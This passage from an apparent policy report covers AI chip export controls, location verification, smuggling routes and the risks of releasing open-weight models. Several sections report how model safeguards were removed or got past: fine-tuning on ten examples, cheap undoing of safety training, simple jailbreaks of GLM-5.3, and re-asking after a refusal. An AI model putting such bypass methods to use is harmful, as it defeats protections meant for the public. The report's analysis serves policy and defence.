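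A supplier worried about misuse mainly needs to know what a model is for, and even a perfect classifier couldn't show that. It could show that a Kenyan university had trained a small model, but not whether the model was for diagnosing malaria or writing malware. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't check what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

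If the records don't match what the customer declared, the provider can ask for an explanation, suspend the account or inform the government. Customers can avoid this by moving to a provider in a country without such rules, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme would need wide international support.

### What 1,000 chips can do

Suppose a development bank pays for a pool of 1,000 H100s for universities in West Africa. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the universities would have to keep every chip working on one model for about eight years. A developer with 100,000 H100s could do it in 30 days.

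The H100 came out in 2022, and a pool bought today would probably have faster chips. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s in the figures used by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If developers can use both chips equally efficiently, the sums change as follows:

| Pool | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Over 9 months | 8 years |
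| 1,000 B200s | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Under 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 30 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Just over a day | 11 days |

The pool is far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time, but it could train a fairly strong one. DeepSeek reported that the final run for V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A thousand H100s provide that many in just under four months. The run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Universities without DeepSeek's expertise would probably fail to match V3, but the reporting rules wouldn't require them to disclose the attempt.

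People are much more likely to use the pool to adapt and run models that already exist. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on ten million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or ten seconds of the pool's time, though loading the model would take longer. An attacker might need far fewer tokens, since Qi and colleagues overcame GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

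Running a model doesn't take many chips either. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen, so the pool could run about 30 copies of a large model at once. That could be enough for a university to serve thousands of students or for a criminal group to attack many networks.

Surveillance takes even less computing power. In the earlier example, a security service collected 20 billion words a day from Mali's 25 million SIM cards. That is about 27 billion tokens, and a small model with eight billion weights needs around 16 billion operations to process each one. The pool could process a day's messages in about 20 minutes. A year of this would take less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and none of it would count towards the thresholds, which apply only to training.

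Training thresholds therefore do little to prevent misuse of a pool this small. The supplier needs different terms, such as a list of permitted models, named account holders, and usage records that someone outside the recipient government can inspect. The supplier can enforce a list of models if it runs them itself, but that is close to offering an API. Strict monitoring of small pools also reduces privacy. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from these controls.

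### How chips are smuggled

A sharing agreement doesn't help if the chips end up with someone who never signed it. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got round the rules. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count is 466,000. Many of these were newer models, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

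The true amount smuggled could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reached one estimate, 530,000, by starting with indictments and press reports, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. It reached another, 700,000, from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

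An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical scheme, in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI also lists the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identifies purchases by universities as another route.

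The West African pool would hardly matter to China. Smuggling all 1,000 of its chips there would add about 0.2% to the number already smuggled. The chips could matter more to a buyer with few other sources of them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

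Small shipments that need no licence can also add up. The AI Diffusion rule, which the United States has since withdrawn, would have let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* called this a major gap because there was no limit on each country's total for these imports. A hundred shell companies could have imported 170,000 chips a year.

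### Checking where a chip is

A supplier can check a chip's location from a distance by timing its replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code based on a built-in secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore in six milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so tampering makes the chip look farther away and draws attention to it.

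This method gives only a chip's maximum distance from a server, so it can't show that the chip has moved to a different company across the street. It is also less precise where trusted servers are scarce. If a chip in Kigali responds to a server in Nairobi in 20 milliseconds, that shows only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometres of Nairobi, an area that includes parts of more than a dozen countries but not China. The lack of precision is an advantage for the chip's owner, because the method reveals only roughly how far away the chip is and when it is online, and nothing about the data on it.

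CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, compares timed signals with other methods, including visits, inspections by video or post, and inventory software. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to pass, and only visits and timed signals did. Satellite positioning is a poor option because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. CSET also simulated more than ten million scenarios, and visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

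CSET still gives location checks only qualified support. It expects them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. For example, a smuggler can keep a chip disconnected from the internet. The chip will fail the check, but it can keep working, and officials won't know where it is. An honest owner whose connection fails will look the same at first, so someone still has to visit. CSET therefore recommends using inspections alongside timed signals.

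Estimates of the cost depend on what they include. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". These sums are small compared with the price of the chips.

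Random visits need not be expensive either. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would cost about $2.5 million a year and give a 95% chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months. A single shared pool might need only one or two surprise visits a year. An inspector could also ask to see who had been using the machines, which timed signals can't show.

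Researchers have already demonstrated timed signals on H100s, using servers rented from Google, but the industry has resisted a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Its representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, though, and he co-sponsored the bill the industry opposes.

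### The Chip Security Act

That bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require these checks. The department could choose among several methods, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular on-site audits, timed signals, and certification by a company that is headquartered in America and keeps secure control of the chips. Certification would suit a large American cloud company much better than an African university with its own machines.

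In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so smugglers might have time to hide the evidence. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes. The bill would allow but not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

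Congress had not passed the measure by 9 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

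The defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce a licence for remote access to AI chips. Location checks can't detect remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. According to Epoch AI, such rentals were generally legal in April 2026 if neither the customer nor the purpose was on a prohibited list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for organisations that can't import chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule now covers some large rentals.

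Licensing remote access takes more work than licensing shipments, because officials can approve a shipment once, while a cloud customer may change what it runs every day. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for as three separate things to verify. Timing signals sent to a chip can verify only its location, so a supplier of shared computing power would still depend on customer checks and usage records to verify the other two.

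### Other controls built into hardware

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to build stronger controls into chips or the systems around them. They caution that some need fundamental research, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

| Mechanism | How it works | How ready it is | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | The chip answers a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Demonstrated on H100s | Its approximate location and when it is online |
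| Chip registry | Each chip has an identifier, and sellers report every transfer | Mostly needs new rules, but a cheap identifier that resists tampering is unsolved | How many chips it owns |
| Limit on networking | A chip can exchange data quickly only with a small group of others | A proposal that manufacturers would have to design in | The ability to combine chips into a large cluster |
| Remote enforcement | The chip slows down or stops unless it receives a valid permit | A proposal | Independence from whoever issues the permit |
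| Shared control of large runs | A very large job starts only if several parties approve it | A proposal that needs research | The freedom to start such a job alone, and advance notice of it |
| Private monitoring of work | The system confirms an agreed fact, such as the size of a training run | Early research | Only that fact, if the design works |

A limit on networking would suit a supplier that mainly worried about racing. Many universities could run small jobs on the same pool, but nobody could easily connect its chips to others to train a frontier model. The limit would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a few dozen chips are enough to run a model.

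Remote enforcement would give the supplier the most control. If an army seized a data centre in a coup, the supplier could let the permit expire and leave the army with useless machines. But the supplier could do the same to an elected government during a trade dispute, and so could a hacker who stole the means of issuing permits. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls remote disablement "an enormous transfer of power" to the United States.

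The Chip Security Act states that nothing in it requires a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigned for it. This may not reassure foreign buyers. Nvidia insisted that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors after Chinese officials questioned their security in 2025. John Villasenor, a technology policy scholar, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable even with location tracking, because it is a form of surveillance.

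### How long could the controls last?

Better algorithms weaken any threshold expressed in FLOP. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, and the West African pool could then train it in a month. The pool still wouldn't join the race, because the leaders would have moved on to better models, but an old model can still do harm. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary research. Some dangerous models already fall below any practical threshold, because specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, can take very little compute.

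Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and sit in the same building. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange results less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it doesn't show that a frontier run could be spread out the same way. If it becomes practical to spread out larger runs, satellite images and power meters will be less useful. Purchase and rental records would still show who was paying, if governments shared them.

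All these controls depend on buyers needing American chips. According to FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls, former US official Chris McGuire has said that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. A buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but getting enough has been difficult. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

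Even Huawei's output has relied on foreign factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would expand enough by the end of the year to no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese developers are short of compute themselves and would probably take most of any increase. A lower-income country that rejects American inspections may therefore have to wait for a large Chinese cluster, though it could probably get 1,000 chips much sooner.

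## Do access controls still matter when capable models can be downloaded?

A provider can turn a customer away, but this achieves little if the customer can download a similar model. Restrictions on closed models therefore gain time until open-weight models catch up. Their value depends on how long that takes and on what people do in the meantime.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as well as the newest open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with hacking tests, as does *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Others use general tests of ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag of the best open-weight models since January, while *How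 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts it in days for individual models.

| Published in 2026 | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Edwards and Emberson | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| July, AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| October, Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December, Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
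| December, Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| December, AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Claude Mythos 5 to the publication of Kimi's weights |

Some of these figures may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that are already online.

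People who download a model also need the hardware to run it, as the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert pointed out soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to 4o4-ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 19 H100 chips. But people can rent those chips, and they won't need them for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. By then, cloud companies and chip exporters can't stop people from running models with those capabilities.

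Project Glasswing shows how defenders can use the delay. Its members had been finding serious flaws with Mythos Preview for more than four months when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, judge the two models similarly strong at building exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On Lee and Barry's broader set of tests, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from about February, before Mythos Preview, so defenders' head start may have been longer for other hacking skills. By late May, defenders had used only part of this head start because repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

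### Why a release can't be undone

Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them and usually doesn't know who has them. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says that open-weight models have "no undo button". If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a warning and a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

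Most of the safeguards on a hosted model don't come with the download. Safety classifiers and usage records are separate systems on the provider's servers, and someone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. The download does include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only adjusted the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

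Attackers may not even need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells the Claude models, which did better in this comparison, but government testers have had similar results with other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI dealt with DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

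Honest users can weaken safeguards by accident. CFG cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning made models less safe, often without standard tests detecting the change. A university that trains a model to give crop advice in a local language could, without noticing, make it give worse answers about self-harm.

### The dispute over marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for judging the risk of an open-weight release. An analyst names the threat, assesses how serious it already is without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Using these steps, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same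 tools. They judged it considerable for sexual deepfakes of real people, which users were already making with open image models. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead.

Critics such as CFG reply that people may discover they have crossed a dangerous threshold only after criminals have used the model. A provider can withdraw a hosted model it has misjudged but can't undo a permanent release, so the same uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution before a permanent release. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows for this caution but doesn't determine how much an irreversible mistake should count.

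The choice of baseline matters just as much. When Moonshot tested its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploiting real software flaws, it solved 81% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%, so compared with that model, the release of K3.1 Pro added nothing on this test. But Kimi K3, from July, had solved only 33.3%. A government deciding whether to block K3.1 Pro alone should compare it with V4.1-Flash. To judge whether open models as a whole have become more dangerous, it should compare them with K3 or earlier models.

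The result also depends on the task. V4.1-Flash did better on Moonshot's test, but no earlier open-weight model had matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer test networks, so K3.1 Pro probably added to what open-weight models could do.

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws no longer holds, because open models are now far better at exploiting them than they were in early 2024. The makers of Firefox publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update that contains it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each.

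There is much less evidence of actual damage. By 6 October, before that month's wave of critical flaws, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert took this as an argument against a ban. But the lack of known cases was never strong evidence, because a criminal who runs a private copy leaves no records with a provider, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

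Commercial interests complicate the argument over open-weight models. A source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on these models every three to five months, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, wants more such models. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute supports open models for a less commercial reason, saying they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Government tests are a better guide to the danger of open models than either side's publicity, but they can't show how much weight to give the risk of concentrated power.

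### When does a harmless verdict expire?

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 in July was fairly reassuring. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on a test network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models gained it 20 times on average.

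Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much additional training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai likewise made GLM-5.3 purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The weights of K3 and GLM-5.2 were already public by then, so anyone with enough chips and skill could in principle have done similar training without needing a second release. Few criminals have those means, but some governments do.

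Testing a model only as released therefore understates the risk. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it added at most a little to what other open models could do. This kind of test is a much better basis for a decision that can't be reversed, but the result still depended on the training methods available in 2025.

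Better tools, such as software that lets an old model operate laboratory design programs, can also invalidate an earlier assessment of its risks. So can a fall in running costs that makes thousands of attempts affordable.

### Safeguards that survive a download

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. Moonshot says it took cyberattack material out of K3.1 Pro's training for this reason. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81% for the released version.

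The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept more than four fifths of its improvement over K3 and still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. One explanation is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the cuts presumably affected only the later training. Another is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program works can often identify how it could fail, and Moonshot could hardly remove that ability without ruining the product.

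Filtering looks more promising for biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

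That much training takes little compute, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100. An attacker would find it harder to collect and sort so much relevant text, so the safeguard should hinder a lone novice more than a state laboratory. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so an internet connection could undo some of the benefit. Nobody has publicly shown that the results hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

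### Release in tiers

CFG proposes that developers release models more openly the more convincingly they can show that doing so is safe. Public bodies such as AISI would define the danger thresholds and tests. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets the standard. A small translation model might need no special permission, while one that could break into company networks would stay on the developer's servers until defences had improved.

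OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 and looked for signs of misuse between stages. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone put them online about a week later. Limiting weights to a large group of vetted people is therefore a fragile control, because one leak makes the weights public.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues easily got past those safeguards a month later, which suggests that two weeks was not enough. A delay of several months would at least have given software makers more time to fix their products.

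Tiers also need wide support, because attackers can turn to whichever developer is most permissive. CFG points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of frontier models doesn't cover open ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a tier system without China would mostly restrict developers who were already more cautious.

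### What developers in poorer countries use

Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). Worldwide, people have built more than 150,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, compared with 83,000 on Google's. Munga attributes the choice to price, access and control. An open model has no fee per request, and a developer can adapt it to a language that commercial providers serve badly. A foreign company also can't change the model or take it away.

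Developers who build on a Chinese model don't necessarily prefer Chinese models. Uganda's Sunflower, a model for several languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, but its developer has used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma costs about the same to train and needs less compute to run. It also fits on a phone and handles speech as well as text, which is important where many people can't read.

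Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University, that a free licence doesn't help much without chips, data and trained staff. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology that serves development, has not yet recognised any AI system.

Sunflower's example suggests that much of the benefit comes from small models far from the frontier. This kind of work could continue if governments limited only the release of the strongest models' weights. The limits would be harder on a bank or a national security team that needs a very capable model but can't get, or doesn't trust, a hosted one.

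### Do restrictions push users towards weaker safeguards?

Some users do switch to another model when a closed one blocks them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack, and the hidden platform that served life scientists passed blocked requests to more permissive models. Chinese developers advertise open models as an alternative. When a US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, Z.ai timed the opening of GLM-5.2 for 5:21, the time of day the order had arrived, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). TensorFeed suggests that the order gave developers a new reason to keep local copies of open weights. Nobody seems to have counted how many users left closed models, and Munga's account implies that price and fit would have drawn many of them to open models anyway.

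Attackers who have to switch to a downloadable model lose several months of capability, which is the purpose of the restriction. Honest users who switch lose the same amount, and may also lose classifiers that would have caught a mistake or a stolen account. The provider can no longer observe either group. OpenAI learned of the Chinese police campaign against critics only because an officer used ChatGPT to polish reports, while most of the monitoring apparently ran on open models that no company could observe. Because honest users far outnumber attackers, banning a whole country makes many honest users switch, and blocking particular requests affects fewer of them.

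### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, of CSET, argued in 2025 that governments shouldn't rely on non-proliferation to prevent AI misuse. Once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it falls quickly. To keep the ability from spreading, governments would have to watch more and more people with ever more ordinary computers. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. Restrictions can still help in this approach by lengthening the buffer.

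In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe likewise wants to move beyond trying to deny attackers the best models. Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open models to run long romance and investment scams in convincing local language with little supervision. A country whose language few foreign fraudsters speak could lose some protection. Its banks could prepare by delaying large payments to new recipients, which would work whichever model the fraudster used.

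The objection to adaptation is that many institutions are too slow. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The mismatch may be worse in poorer states. A five-month buffer could end before a ministry that sets its budget once a year was able to hire anyone. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union counted 139 countries with an active national team for responding to computer attacks, which left more than 50 without one. Extending the buffer from five months to eight would help a bank with its own engineers, but not a ministry that needs two years to adapt.

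Suppliers can build some defences on everyone's behalf. If Mozilla shortens the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, Firefox users in Malawi are safer without their government doing anything. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers want to build, wherever they live. But nobody abroad will repair a land registry or restore a district hospital's records. Offline backups, a response team and someone paid to install updates take years to put in place, so a donor would have to fund them before anyone knew which model the attackers would use.

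## What happened when the United States restricted other countries' access?

Since January 2025, the United States has twice tried to restrict other countries' access to advanced AI. The AI Diffusion rule would have limited exports of chips and model weights to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026, the same administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's hosted models, then lifted the ban after 18 days.

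### The AI Diffusion rule

In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls beyond China to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials feared that Chinese companies would use data centres there to get round the controls. Sales to those countries now needed a licence. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to give up its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. American officials liked the result but thought the process too slow to repeat deal by deal, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). In its last week in office, President Biden's administration published a rule for the whole world, with three tiers:

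| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and 11 other European countries | No national cap | Exempt from licensing, on conditions |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Kenya | A cap for each country | Licence required |
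| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Sudan | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

All 18 exempt allies were high-income countries. None was African, as Brookings pointed out.

Each tier-two country could import the computing power of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country could double this cap by signing an agreement with the United States. The cap didn't vary with population, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same as Switzerland, with nine million. It also covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculates that 50,000 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion, had the same computing power as 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s.

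Most poor countries would never have reached the cap. Fifty thousand H100s need about 64 megawatts before cooling, and few African developers can afford even one H100. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, in which 1% had specialised chips on their own premises and 4% paid to use them in the cloud. The rest worked on ordinary laptops or used free online services. Malaysia had far more to lose, because its data-centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The American worry about China had some basis there, since ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity.

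Companies could get more chips by proving they were secure. A cloud company based in the United States or a tier-one country could apply once for permission to build in most of the world, provided it kept at least three quarters of its computing power in the United States and tier-one countries and no more than 7% in any one tier-two country. A company based in a tier-two country could apply for up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It had to meet security standards and promise not to use the chips for human-rights abuses such as large-scale surveillance.

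This second route depended on a company's conduct, but many African companies would have struggled to use it. Applicants had to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers, but Huawei and other Chinese companies have built much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Brookings also doubted that African governments could meet the licensing requirements for model weights, because they lacked the means to enforce safeguards against threats such as biological weapons.

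The control on weights had no immediate effect, since no model had yet passed the threshold. It exempted open-weight models, and the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models improved. CSIS warned that the exemption gave developers in tier two a reason to publish their weights, and could let China, which publishes the most open models, lead the alternative to American AI.

The American companies Nvidia and Oracle argued that the chip caps would give China the market for hardware too. Biden's officials replied that China couldn't meet its own demand for chips, let alone export many, and that Huawei didn't appear to have equipped a single data centre abroad with its advanced AI chips. Huawei's later production difficulties suggest that the officials were right, at least for the rule's first two years. CSIS thought it more likely that a group of tier-two countries would gradually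 build a modest AI industry of their own to depend less on the United States. It also objected to the argument that most of these countries were never going to compete anyway, because forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it can't win.

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The caps therefore never stopped a shipment. Chinese open-weight models spread around the world without the caps in force, so their success doesn't show that the rule would have backfired.

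### What replaced it

The department promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce a new rule, and the old one remained law in the meantime. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion rule in case the government's position changed.

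Policy towards China loosened in one respect. In January 2026 the department began reviewing licence applications for certain advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A product's sales to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States, and the buyer had to run know-your-customer checks. At the end of May the department reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it receives the chips, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports.

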